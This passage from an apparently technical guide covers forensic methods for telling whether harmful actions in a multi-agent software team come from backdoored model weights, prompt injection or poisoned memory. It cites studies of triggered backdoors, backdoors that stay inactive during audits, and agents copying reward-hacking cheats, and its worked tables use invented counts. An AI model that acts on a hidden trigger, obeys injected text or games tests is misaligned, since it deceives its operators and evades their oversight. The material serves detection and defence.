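Starting with everything suspect and cleaning one thing at a time takes four cells instead of eight, but it can miss a rule that is stored in two places. Suppose the weights and a note in memory each contain a complete copy of the rule. Replacing only the weights or deleting only the note leaves one copy in place, so the count doesn't fall and the investigator may wrongly clear both. The full test includes the cells where both are clean, and there the count falls.

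The opposite case is a hybrid, which Matsuoka describes as a weak tendency in the weights that something in the context completes. The behaviour would be frequent only in the cell with all three suspect versions. Swapping out any one of them would remove the behaviour, so each would look like the whole cause. Shah shows the same effect with two steps that cause a failure only together. When the steps are tested separately, each looks fully responsible, and their effects add up to about twice the real total.

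The eight-cell test is inferred from related work, and no published study has validated it. Shah's software can swap the model, edit the history or replace a tool result, but Shah checked its estimates only on artificial cases with known causes. *BackdoorAgent* replaces one component of an agent with an attacked version and leaves the others unchanged, but its purpose is to study attacks rather than diagnose them. *ExpGuard* (2026) replays an agent from the same saved point both with its original stored experience and with a neutralised version of it, which is close to swapping the standing context.

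The test is hard to check against real incidents. As of August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public case in which investigators confirmed a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. In a fair trial, researchers would plant each kind of cause in test teams of agents, and investigators would run the procedure without knowing which cause had been planted.

If the counts suggest that the text caused the behaviour, the investigator still has to find where that text entered the system. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which the research agent GPT-Researcher gave a wrong answer. The log narrowed the cause to the agent's document store, but any of 1,518 function calls in the program could have let in the bad text. The paper's tool, Origin, groups these calls by the kind of source they read from. Across eight incidents in five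 applications, an analyst using Origin found the right call every time. Origin covers only injections and poisoned memory or documents, so it is useful after the swap test but can't replace it.

### Changing the action that the text requests

A prompt injection can produce the same test result as a backdoor. Suppose the web page told coder A to install the package, and the downloaded model obeyed in 94 runs while the reference model obeyed in 3. The downloaded model may have a backdoor involving that package, or it may be more likely to obey any injected instruction.

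Models differ widely in how often they follow injected text, even when no one has tampered with the models themselves. In a NIST evaluation that Matsuoka cites, DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to send credentials out in 37% of the relevant runs after reading injected text, compared with an average of 4% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 set-ups.

An attacker can also create the weakness deliberately. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, added poisoned examples to the data used to train models to follow instructions safely. The examples rewarded obeying an injected request instead of the original one, but they contained no fixed trigger and no particular harmful action, so the harmful action still came from the injected text. On a scale where 1 means that the model always completes the injected task and drops its own, Llama-3-8b-Instruct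 averaged 0.39 after clean training and 0.66 after poisoned training. Its accuracy on general-knowledge questions barely changed, at 63.4% after clean training and 63.6% after poisoned training.

To tell the explanations apart, the investigator keeps the suspect weights and changes the page's request to the agent. The new request should be as similar as possible to the original, such as one for a harmless package with a similar name. If it were much safer, the model might obey only because it no longer had a reason to refuse. Another version of the page omits only the request. The table gives invented counts per 100 runs.

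| Version of the page | Backdoor: installs original package | Backdoor: installs substitute | Obedience: installs original package | Obedience: installs substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 94 | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| Request for the substitute | 92 | 2 | 1 | 91 |
| No request, other text unchanged | 93 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If coder A keeps installing the original package when nothing in its context names that package, the page triggered an action that came from the weights. If coder A instead installs whichever package the page specifies, the action came from the page. The standing context has to be clean, because a note in memory could also make coder A install the same package every time.

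Sometimes the agent will install neither package. The edit may have removed a backdoor's trigger, which could be the package's name or the wording of the request. The investigator then has to make smaller edits and try several substitutes before concluding that the text was responsible.

This test alone would misclassify one kind of backdoor. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, trained models to carry out any instruction that appeared between two copies of a trigger. The weights caused the model to obey the instruction, but the action depended on the text. After further training to resist injections, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters never followed five ordinary kinds of injection in a test with a phishing address, but it followed the triggered kind in 98.2% of trials. The same model also answered simple questions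 injected as instructions in 90% of trials, so the behaviour was not tied to one request.

In the changed-action test, the action would change with the text, which would suggest simple obedience. To find the backdoor, the investigator has to keep the request and replace the words around it. A generally obedient model should still comply fairly often, but in a model like the one Chen and colleagues built, compliance should drop sharply once the trigger is gone. Ordinary injections also depend on their wording, so the investigator should compare the size of the drop with the drop in the reference model.

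### What can mislead the swap test

A model file can include a chat template, so the investigator has to swap the template separately from the weights. The investigator also has to swap adapters and the inference engine separately, since a different version of the engine may format tool calls differently.

Often no known-clean version of the suspect model is available for comparison. Matsuoka notes that this can be true even for someone who has all of the model's parameters. The company could use the model the supplier started from instead, but fine-tuning also changes a model's skills, so if the starting model never installs the package, it may have failed to reach that stage of the task. A better control, if the company can obtain one, is a model fine-tuned from the same starting point on data known to be clean.

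Without any reference, the investigator can still run the four cells with suspect weights and the changed-action test. If several unrelated models perform the same unusual action when given the full context, the text is probably responsible. If only the suspect model does, it could have a backdoor, or it could be more obedient or more skilled than the others. The strongest evidence that the weights are responsible would then be a specific harmful action that continues after the investigator removes every instruction that could explain it.

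Random variation affects low rates most. Suppose a backdoor activates in 4% of triggered runs. In 100 runs with each set of weights, there might be four harmful actions with the suspect weights and none with the reference weights, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The investigator needs more runs, and should interleave runs from different cells in random order so that a change in the test environment doesn't affect just one cell.

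Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's behaviour varied even when they fixed every setting they could control. When they asked it for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file. They attribute such differences to the model's sampling, small changes in the assembled context and the timing of outside services. The investigator should therefore decide in advance what counts as the harmful action, because a search for one exact command would miss another command with the same effect.

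The trigger can also lie outside the saved conversation. The models in the SilentCall experiments responded to the year in the system prompt, so a harness that inserts today's date could switch the behaviour on or off during a replay. The test system needs a clock set to the time of the incident. A replay can add a trigger by accident too. *ContextBench* (2025) includes test models that answer science questions wrongly when a system log indicates that someone is auditing them. A stand-in tool with "test" or "audit" in its output could activate such a backdoor, or suppress one that activates only when the model sees no sign of an audit.

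These failures can keep a backdoor from showing up in any of the eight cells. Low counts in every cell are therefore not a clean result unless the unchanged replay has already reproduced the incident.

### When the model is available only through an API

Many companies use models through a provider's API, so they can't hash the weights, install a reference model or see the final prompt. Shah notes that hosted models can give different replies to the same input even at temperature 0, and users can't set the temperature on some leading models. The provider may also have updated the model since the incident.

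The company can still change the text, which is the only access AttriGuard needs. Whenever an agent proposes a tool call, He and colleagues rerun the step with outside text rewritten to keep its information but make it less able to direct the agent. A call that the user's request supports should remain, while one caused by an injection should disappear or change. No fixed attack succeeded across four models and two benchmarks. Attackers who knew the defence and could refine their text against it succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5.

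He and colleagues assume that the attacker can't modify the weights. If the attacker can, the result is ambiguous, because rewriting a page can remove a backdoor's passive trigger as easily as an injected instruction. *AgentSentry* (2026) similarly tests whether the action depends on the outside text. It would find dependence both for a backdoor with its trigger on a web page and for an injection on that page.

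The changed-action test helps here because it needs no access to the weights. The table gives the conclusions that different results would support.

| Result through the API | What the company can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The action changes with the request in the text | The service followed that text | Whether someone made the model unusually obedient, or trained it to obey after a trigger |
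| The action stays the same when the request changes or disappears, with clean standing context | The text that the company sent did not specify the action | Whether the rule is in the weights or in the provider's hidden prompt, template or other software |
| Cleaning the company's memory or system prompt stops the action | The standing context contributed to it | Whether it contained the instruction or only a trigger |
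| The action never comes back | Very little | Whether the provider changed the model, the replay lost the trigger or the action is rare |

A model from another company can help locate suspicious text. *AttnTrace* (2025), a method for tracing a harmful output back to the passages that led to it, uses an open model as a stand-in when the original is unavailable. This makes sense for an injection that would influence both models. But if the original has a backdoor, the stand-in lacks it and may not help explain why the original responded to a passage.

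The model's written reasoning is weak evidence too. Gruber and Hilgert report that providers increasingly encrypt it and show only a summary, and that reasoning models often leave out cues that influenced their answers. An API customer can therefore show that a service behaves as if it contained a hidden rule, but can't establish that the rule is in the weights. The provider could test further by running the exact final prompt on both the deployed weights and a trusted earlier version, with and without the provider's hidden instructions.

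## Measuring whether clean behaviour is preserved

To check whether a model still behaves normally on clean inputs, without its trigger, an investigator has to test separately whether the suspect model is as capable as the reference model and whether the malicious behaviour ever appears. An agent might complete every task correctly but upload a password file during 1% of them, while another might have lost some skill in fine-tuning without ever doing anything malicious.

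An investigator who doesn't know the trigger can't guarantee that an input is clean. Investigators therefore test with ordinary tasks and assume that nearly all of them lack the trigger.

### Comparing ability with a non-inferiority test

Suppose the company gives the downloaded model and the reference model the same 2,000 coding tasks in the same harness, with these invented results:

| | Downloaded model succeeds | Downloaded model fails |
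|---|---|---|
| Reference model succeeds | 1,200 | 70 |
| Reference model fails | 54 | 676 |

The reference model solves 63.5% of the tasks and the downloaded model 62.7%, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show how to work out the uncertainty in such a difference. Let b be the number of tasks that only the reference solves, c the number that only the suspect solves, and N the total. The estimated loss d and its standard error are

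$$d = \frac{b-c}{N} = \frac{70-54}{2000} = 0.008, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/N - d^2}{N}} \approx 0.0056.$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of d, from about −0.3 to 1.9 points. A negative loss would mean the downloaded model is better.

Before running the test, the company has to choose a margin, the smallest loss it would consider unacceptable. With a margin of 2 points, the downloaded model passes because the whole interval is below 2. This result, called non-inferiority, means that the model may be slightly worse, but a loss of 2 points or more is implausible given the data. With a margin of 1 point, the model would fail on the same data, so someone who chose the margin after seeing the results could choose one that gave the verdict they wanted.

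The margin should reflect a difference that matters in practice. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points for compressed coding models. The smallest gain it found from moving from a 3-billion to a 7-billion-parameter model was larger, at 5.2 points.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that clean behaviour is preserved. If the company had run only 200 tasks, with 7 that only the reference solved and 5 that only the suspect solved, the difference would not be significant on an ordinary test. But the interval would run from about −2.4 to 4.4 points, so a serious loss would still be possible. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none used a numerical margin stated in advance.

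The comparison also has to be paired, meaning that it compares the two models' results task by task. If the company treated the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of tasks, the interval in the main example would widen to about −2.2 to 3.8 points, and the downloaded model would fail.

Singh gives a formula for the number of tasks needed. Adapted to this test, it is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{m-\delta}\right)^2 p_d,$$

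where m is the margin, δ the true loss and p_d the share of tasks on which the models disagree. It gives an 80% chance of passing. With 6.2% disagreement and a 2-point margin, the company needs about 1,200 tasks if the models are equally good, but about 3,400 if the downloaded one is really 0.8 points worse. The four agents on the downloaded model also do three different jobs, and a pooled score could hide a loss in one of them. With only 500 tasks for a job and the same rate of disagreement, the interval would extend about 2.2 points each way. The model could then pass only by scoring better than the reference.

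Agents' scores also vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average try, but only 15.5% on every one of five tries. Running each task several times narrows the interval. The company should average the runs for each task before comparing the models, because counting five runs of one task as five separate tasks would make the interval too narrow.

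### What a small difference can hide

A small net loss can hide many changes in opposite directions. Singh compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but the first version alone solved about 9% of the problems, and the second alone solved another 9%. In the company's example, the 70 tasks that only the reference model solved are worth examining. If most of them involve payments, for instance, the downloaded model may have a problem with payments that the average hides.

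Some disagreement is normal even without tampering. Kübler and colleagues note that the same model can give different answers on different hardware, or when the server processes a request alongside different requests. Running the reference model twice shows how much disagreement to expect from such causes. The company should also score both models with identical software. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from the same model-written text, measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

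Fine-tuning alone can also lower a model's score. In the SilentCall experiments, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter agents scored 6 to 8 points below the original model on a tool-use benchmark, but Pallakonda and colleagues found similar drops in a model they fine-tuned only on clean data.

A higher score does not rule out a backdoor either. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks in which a small amount of poisoned training data both planted a backdoor and improved the agent's ordinary performance. Evaluators could easily take the improvement as a sign that training had gone well.

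### What zero harmful actions can establish

Suppose each clean trial has a probability p of producing the harmful action, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no harmful action in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications with a new procedure and might conclude that it had no risk.

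Wang and Mannby trained a model to write insecure code in multi-agent settings. It added no flaws in 108 single-agent trials, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at which it adds flaws when working alone is about 2.7%.

This bound is optimistic, because the 108 trials were six runs of each of 18 tasks. If all six runs of a task always had the same result, there would be only 18 independent trials, and the bound would be about 15%. The right bound is between these two figures and depends on how similar the repeated runs are.

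More clean trials lower the upper bound on the rate of malicious calls, but only for inputs like those tested. One backdoored agent in Pallakonda and colleagues' study made no malicious calls in 1,000 clean trials, which puts its rate on such inputs below about 0.3%. When the trigger was present, the same agent made the malicious call 99.7% of the time.

A single harmful action in testing can be more informative than a long run of clean results. Another of their agents made the malicious call in three of 1,000 clean trials (0.3%). Three failures would barely change the score on an ability test, but three uploads of a user's credentials to the same unexplained address would justify an investigation. The company should therefore read every such case and check whether the reference model ever does the same.

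### The chance of including a rare trigger

If the trigger appears in a share q of ordinary inputs, the chance that a random sample of n inputs includes it at least once is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a trigger appears in one in 100,000 inputs and the model always responds to it, 10,000 tests have about a 9.5% chance of triggering the behaviour at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 tests. If the model responds to the trigger only 80% of the time, the chance with 10,000 tests falls to about 7.7%.

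A deployed service that handles 20,000 requests a day would receive the same trigger about once every five days. An attacker who can send requests could send it at any time. If the trigger is the name of one of the company's customers, even a large public benchmark may never include it.

Replaying the company's own past requests gives a more realistic sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from recent conversations and having a new model write another. Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it classified 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with almost all of those from traditional tests. Realistic replays might therefore expose a backdoor that stays inactive when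 the model detects signs of a test.

OpenAI says that even at its scale, the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. By the formula above, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations again has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Level accuracy during successful attacks

Adding the trigger to a test doesn't help if the test scores only the final result. *BackdoorAgent* includes a benchmark that shows why. It covers four applications: answering questions from documents, writing code, using websites and driving a simulated car. Its seven attacks enter through different parts of the agent:

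- **Planning:** BadChain and BadAgent
- **Memory:** PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG and AgentPoison
- **Tools or environment:** AdvAgent and DemonAgent

At every step, the software logs the context, the agent's internal state, its plan, any retrieved memory and the tool's response. An investigator can use this log to find where the harmful content entered and which later decisions it affected, even if the agent finished its task.

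The table gives four results from the benchmark. The last column is accuracy on the same triggered runs used to measure attack success.

| Application and model | Attack | Attack success rate | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen2.5-72B | AgentPoison | 88.3% | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Code, GPT-5.2 | TrojanRAG | 85.9% | 84.7% | 88.3% |
| Web, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | BadChain | 97.4% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
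| Code, GPT-4o mini | TrojanRAG | 92.9% | 59.0% | 45.3% |

In the coding application, the attacks try to make the agent do something destructive, such as delete a database, while it still appears to write correct code. The benchmark judges the code with unit tests, which check whether a program gives the right outputs, so an agent can pass them and delete the database in the same run. Accuracy does sometimes fall, as in the GPT-4o mini result, so a drop is worth investigating, but unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

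The question-answering results are harder to interpret. The attacker's aim is a wrong answer, yet one attack on Qwen2.5-72B has a 93.9% success rate and 72.1% accuracy on the same runs. The two figures can't both be right if success means a wrong final answer. One of the paper's examples of preserved accuracy is also mistaken. Kimi K2's accuracy under AgentPoison is 73.8% in the text but 56.4% in the table, well below the 71.3% without an attack.

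The benchmark also can't show whether clean behaviour is preserved, because it doesn't report how a compromised agent performs without the trigger. Most of its attacks work through the context, which further limits its use for studying model-level backdoors. BadAgent, which Wang and colleagues originally trained into the weights, succeeded in only 7% to 27% of triggered runs in this benchmark.

The SilentCall experiments are better evidence about the weights. When the trigger was present, 95% to 97% of the malicious calls came alongside the call the user wanted. A test that checked only for the correct call would have marked nearly all of these runs as successes.

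Final replies can mislead even when nobody has attacked the agent. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business tasks such as customer support and payments. For four systems, grading only the reply gave success rates 10.5 to 11.0 points higher than also checking the agent's actions and the resulting state of the system.

### Measuring actions, refusals and output distributions

For each clean task, the company can list the tool calls it might reasonably require. The list should specify arguments as well as tool names, since the same upload command can send a file to the company's server or to an attacker's. A run should pass only if the agent completes the task and makes no calls outside the list. The company can then apply the paired test to this stricter score.

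The agent's own record of its calls may be incomplete because an ordinary install command can start other programs. *AgentCanary* (2026) also records new processes, changed files, network traffic and other changes to the system. The company can use these records to check what happened after the agent made a call.

Refusals should be counted separately, because a model that refuses more tasks scores lower even if it could have completed them, and a model that refuses less may score higher. *AgentTrap* (2026), which tests whether agents carry out malicious behaviour in third-party add-ons, records unnecessary refusals on harmless tasks separately. For malicious tasks, it also distinguishes agents that blocked the attack from those that never reached the point where it could happen. The same distinction applies to the zero-event bound. If 40 of 108 runs stop before the agent could have installed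 a package, only the other 68 test whether it would install a malicious one, and the bound rises from 2.7% to 4.3%.

Refusal rates may not reveal a backdoor, though. On XSTest, which tests for excessive caution, Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned models scored higher than those fine-tuned on clean data. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart.

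Both models can also give the same most likely answer but differ in how often they produce other answers. To detect this, the company has to sample many replies to each prompt and compare the distributions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test of whether an API serves the model it advertises. For each prompt, the test takes one reply from the API and several from a trusted copy, and finds where the API's reply ranks among the copy's replies. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. For the company's downloaded model, an uneven spread would be less informative, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes the distribution.

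A more specific comparison would count how often each model contacts an unknown server or installs an unrequested package. The company has to take the same number of samples from both models, because models without a known backdoor also produce rare bad outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five ordinary models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request and the least random decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 answers per request and more random decoding, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%.

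Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate how often such rare events occur using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than drawing from the original model. They adjust a copy of the model to produce harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. However, the copy has to produce the behaviour in question more often than the original does. A copy that complies with more harmful requests won't necessarily be more likely to install a particular malicious package, so the method may not help much until the investigator has some idea of what the backdoor does.

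## Measuring activation agent by agent

Comparing the downloaded model with the reference model can show that the downloaded weights are suspect. But four agents in the software team run those weights, and they may not all respond to the same trigger. To find out which ones do, the company can run the whole team under several conditions and count each agent's harmful actions separately. This requires a candidate trigger, such as a customer's name that appeared in the ticket before the bad release.

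### The agent-by-condition table

Suppose the backdoor's rule is again to add a certain package when the context names that customer and the agent may install packages. Only the coders have that permission. The company runs the team 200 times under each of five conditions, with harmless stand-ins for the tools:

- **No trigger:** the ticket names a different customer.
- **One agent:** only coder A's context contains the name.
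- **All agents:** every agent's context contains the name.
- **Near miss:** every agent sees a similar name, or part of the real one.
- **Role changed:** every agent sees the name, but the company has moved coder B's permission to install packages to the tester.

A carrier "fires" if it tries to add the package, even if the harness blocks the attempt. The planner and the release agent run clean weights, so for them the table counts runs in which they adopt or pass along a carrier's bad work. All the counts are invented.

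| Agent | Weights | No trigger | One agent | All agents | Near miss | Role changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coder A | Downloaded | 1 | 187 | 188 | 14 | 186 |
| Coder B | Downloaded | 1 | 3 | 180 | 10 | 5 |
| Tester | Downloaded | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 171 |
| Reviewer | Downloaded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release agent | Reference | 0 | 22 | 40 | 3 | 38 |

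Coder B fires in 180 runs when it sees the name and in 3 when only coder A sees it, so coder B itself apparently has to see the name. When the permission moves to the tester, the tester's count rises from 6 to 171 and coder B's falls to 5. Without the last column, the company might have decided that the tester was safe.

The one-agent condition is harder to set up than it looks. Coder A may repeat the customer's name in its own messages, so the test harness has to replace the name before anyone else reads them. The company should also search each agent's final prompt for the name, because the planner may leave it out of its instructions. In their experiments on prompts that combine across agents, Arif and colleagues logged where each part of a request went, what the compromised agent wrote and whether the attack activated. This kind of log separates two rates that a single count combines.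 If false triggers are rare,

$$P(\text{fires}) \approx P(\text{sees trigger}) \times P(\text{fires} \mid \text{sees trigger}).$$

Suppose coder B fired in 90 of 200 ordinary runs. The name may have been in its input in all 200 runs and triggered it 45% of the time, or in only 100 runs and triggered it 90% of the time. In the second case, a small change in how the planner writes its instructions could put the name in every run and double the harm.

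For the near-miss column, the company can reuse the partial-trigger test of Bullwinkel and colleagues, who drew 100 random selections of trigger tokens at each size, from none to the whole trigger. The empty selections give a baseline. The company should also record the activation rate for each piece, because an average over random pieces can mislead. In one small model, a single punctuation mark from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor.

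Tests on ordinary requests measure how often a backdoor fires without its trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoored agents on 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general ones in each configuration. Backdoors with one-word triggers misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of the general queries, and those with two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. The attack success rate was above 94% throughout. General queries seldom resemble the trigger, so these low rates don't show how often a backdoor would misfire on a similar name. The company should therefore report one false trigger rate for inputs with no trigger and another for near misses.

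### Scores from the triggered runs

The main scores come from the 200 runs in which all the agents saw the name. The rule is supposed to activate the two coders, called the "intended agents". The tester and the reviewer are carriers that should stay dormant. Both coders fired in 172 of the 200 runs.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate for the intended agents | (188 + 180) / 400 | 92% |
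| Activation of carriers that should stay dormant | (6 + 0) / 400 | 1.5% |
| Spread to agents with clean weights | (0 + 40) / 400 | 10% |
| Joint activation of the intended agents | 172 / 200 | 86% |
| Coders' false trigger rate, no trigger | (1 + 1) / 400 | 0.5% |
| Coders' false trigger rate, near miss | (14 + 10) / 400 | 6% |

A score that covers two agents over 200 runs has a denominator of 400. Joint activation is scored once per run, by whether both coders fire, so its denominator is 200.

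The company has to decide which agents are intended to activate before it sees these counts. If it picked the agents that activated most often, it would exaggerate both the attack's success and its precision. When nobody knows the rule for which agents should activate, the company can use half of the runs to guess it and the other half to calculate the scores.

A single average over the whole team would be

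$$\frac{188+180+6+0+0+40}{6 \times 200} = 34.5\%.$$

A team in which every agent misbehaved in 69 of 200 runs would have the same average, but the most likely cause would be something all six agents share, such as a bad system prompt. The average also depends on team size, so adding six agents that never misbehave would cut it to about 17% without changing the backdoor. The backdoor works nearly every time in two of the four carriers and hardly ever in the other two, so their average of 47% wrongly suggests that it works about half the time in each.

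The 10% for spread is also an average. It includes the planner, which finishes before the coders start and so never reads their code. The release agent's own rate is 20%, and even that may be too low. If the reviewer let only 50 of the bad changes through, the release agent published 40 of the 50 it received, or 80%. The reviewer's rejections would then have hidden how often the release agent approves bad changes.

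Joint activation matters when an attack needs several agents at once, for example if one coder adds a malicious function and the other adds the line that calls it. Coder A fired in 94% of runs and coder B in 90%, but those rates alone only show that both fired in somewhere between 84% and 90% of runs. If the coders fired independently, both would fire in 84.6% of runs, or about 169, which is close to the 172 observed. But neither coder fired in 4 runs, compared with the 1.2 expected under independence. The company should read those four runs, because something they have in common, such as an abbreviated customer name, may have kept both coders from firing.

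The possible range is much wider in larger groups. Ten agents that each fire 90% of the time would all fire together in 35% of runs if they were independent, and in 90% if they always agreed. Matsuoka points out that the usual assumption of independent failures is wrong when agents are exposed together, since one email can reach many of them at once. The company therefore has to count directly how often the agents fire together.

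### Why the run is the unit

Each coder might send ten messages in a run, for a total of 4,000 messages over the 200 runs. If the company scored every message and treated them as independent, the 95% interval around a success rate of 92% would run from 91.2% to 92.8%. That interval is far too narrow, because a coder that starts working towards adding the package will usually continue in later messages.

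Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one run of a network simulation, which are one experimental unit observed a million times. The paper recommends calculating uncertainty at the level where the experiment independently redraws its conditions.

Here that level is the run. The company can score each run by the share of its coders that fired, so 172 runs score 1, 24 score 0.5 and 4 score 0. The average is still 92%. The standard deviation is about 0.209, so the standard error is 0.209/√200, or about 0.015, and the 95% interval runs from about 89% to 95%.

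Treating the 400 coder results as independent would give almost the same interval here, because the two coders' results are only weakly related, but that won't always be true. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) ran groups of eight copies of one model that talked in pairs for 30 rounds. They estimated the factor by which counting agents separately overstates the sample size. This factor is the denominator in the earlier formula for how many independent agents a group is worth. The largest they found was 1.91, which makes eight agents worth about four independent ones. In some conditions the correlation was slightly negative, and counting agents separately did not overstate the sample size. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the same estimate of the effect but calculating its uncertainty over whole runs, which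 is safe whether or not the agents' results are correlated.

Repeated runs of the same ticket are related, like the repeated tasks in the tests of clean behaviour. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) recommends that researchers always state which unit they treat as independent. If the company's 200 runs were ten repeats of each of 20 tickets, the independent unit would be the ticket. The company also has to reset every agent's memory between runs, or one bad run could cause the next.

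### Separating activation from persuasion

The release agent has clean weights, so when it publishes bad code, the cause can't be a backdoor of its own. The cause is less clear when a carrier such as coder B misbehaves. The customer's name might have triggered its backdoor, or it might have read coder A's change and followed that example. Coder A's message might also be the trigger itself, as in the peer-count backdoor.

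The company can test coder B alone, with recorded or edited messages in place of its live teammates. The invented counts below are again out of 200 runs.

| What coder B reads | Coder B's weights | Name activates it | Coder A persuades it | Coder A's message activates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name only | Downloaded | 178 | 1 | 1 |
| Coder A's bad change only | Downloaded | 3 | 170 | 170 |
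| Coder A's bad change only | Reference | 2 | 165 | 2 |
| Neither | Downloaded | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Separating the last two explanations requires the reference weights. If an ordinary model follows coder A's example just as often, a backdoor isn't needed to explain coder B's behaviour. After these tests, the company runs the live team again. If coder B then shows the behaviour much more often than it did when tested alone with the name, its teammates are contributing to it.

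Persuasion alone can greatly change how agents behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, without changing the model's weights or planting a trigger. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna broke this rule in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat that the record listed as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

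Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents in which one agent always cheated and each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheating agents reached 30% on the first problem. Treating every cheating agent as a carrier would have led to dozens of false reports of backdoors. But copying doesn't explain all the cheating, because in another experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test.

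These experiments also show how a comparison between agents working alone and agents working together can mislead. In Vaid's first team experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the opening round, before they could see any teammate's work. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. The company therefore has to keep coder B's instructions the same in both settings and change only the messages, or it may blame the teammates for an effect of the prompt.

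The amount of work should also match between solo and group tests. Zheng and colleagues gave their copies private briefs about dividing a budget, then later had them answer an unrelated personality questionnaire. After 30 rounds of conversation, the copies' answers had shifted more than those of copies with the same briefs that hadn't talked. But copies that made the same number of model calls alone showed about three quarters of that extra shift, and the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. A long solo session is therefore a fairer control than a single question.

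What an agent saw earlier can also affect later tests. In Vaid's experiments, after seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. Most of the difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%). Each test of coder B should therefore start with a new context.

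The spread rate depends on which clean model the company uses. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible. If the company replaced the release agent's model, it would have to measure the spread rate again.

### When agents misbehave but the group does not

In the worked example, the attack succeeds on 92% of the coders' trials, but the team publishes malicious code in only 40 of 200 runs (20%). At least one coder activated in 196 runs. If the other 156 of these ended with a rejected change and no release, the attacker controlled the outcome in 20% of runs and disrupted the team's work in another 78%. The company should report both figures, since being unable to release anything also harms the team.

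How a group reaches its decision can widen the gap. This happened in Xiao and colleagues' peer-count experiments, where activated carriers often tied the vote on mathematics questions rather than winning it.

A single agent can also do great damage without having a vote. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed one hostile insider among three ordinary agents running Qwen3.5-9B. In one set of experiments, the agents debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds, and the majority answer of the three ordinary agents became the group's decision. The insider lowered their individual accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4% and the majority's accuracy from 69.1% to 25.6%. In at least 68.5% of debates, the majority chose the wrong answer the insider was promoting, so the insider mostly steered the group instead of just confusing it.

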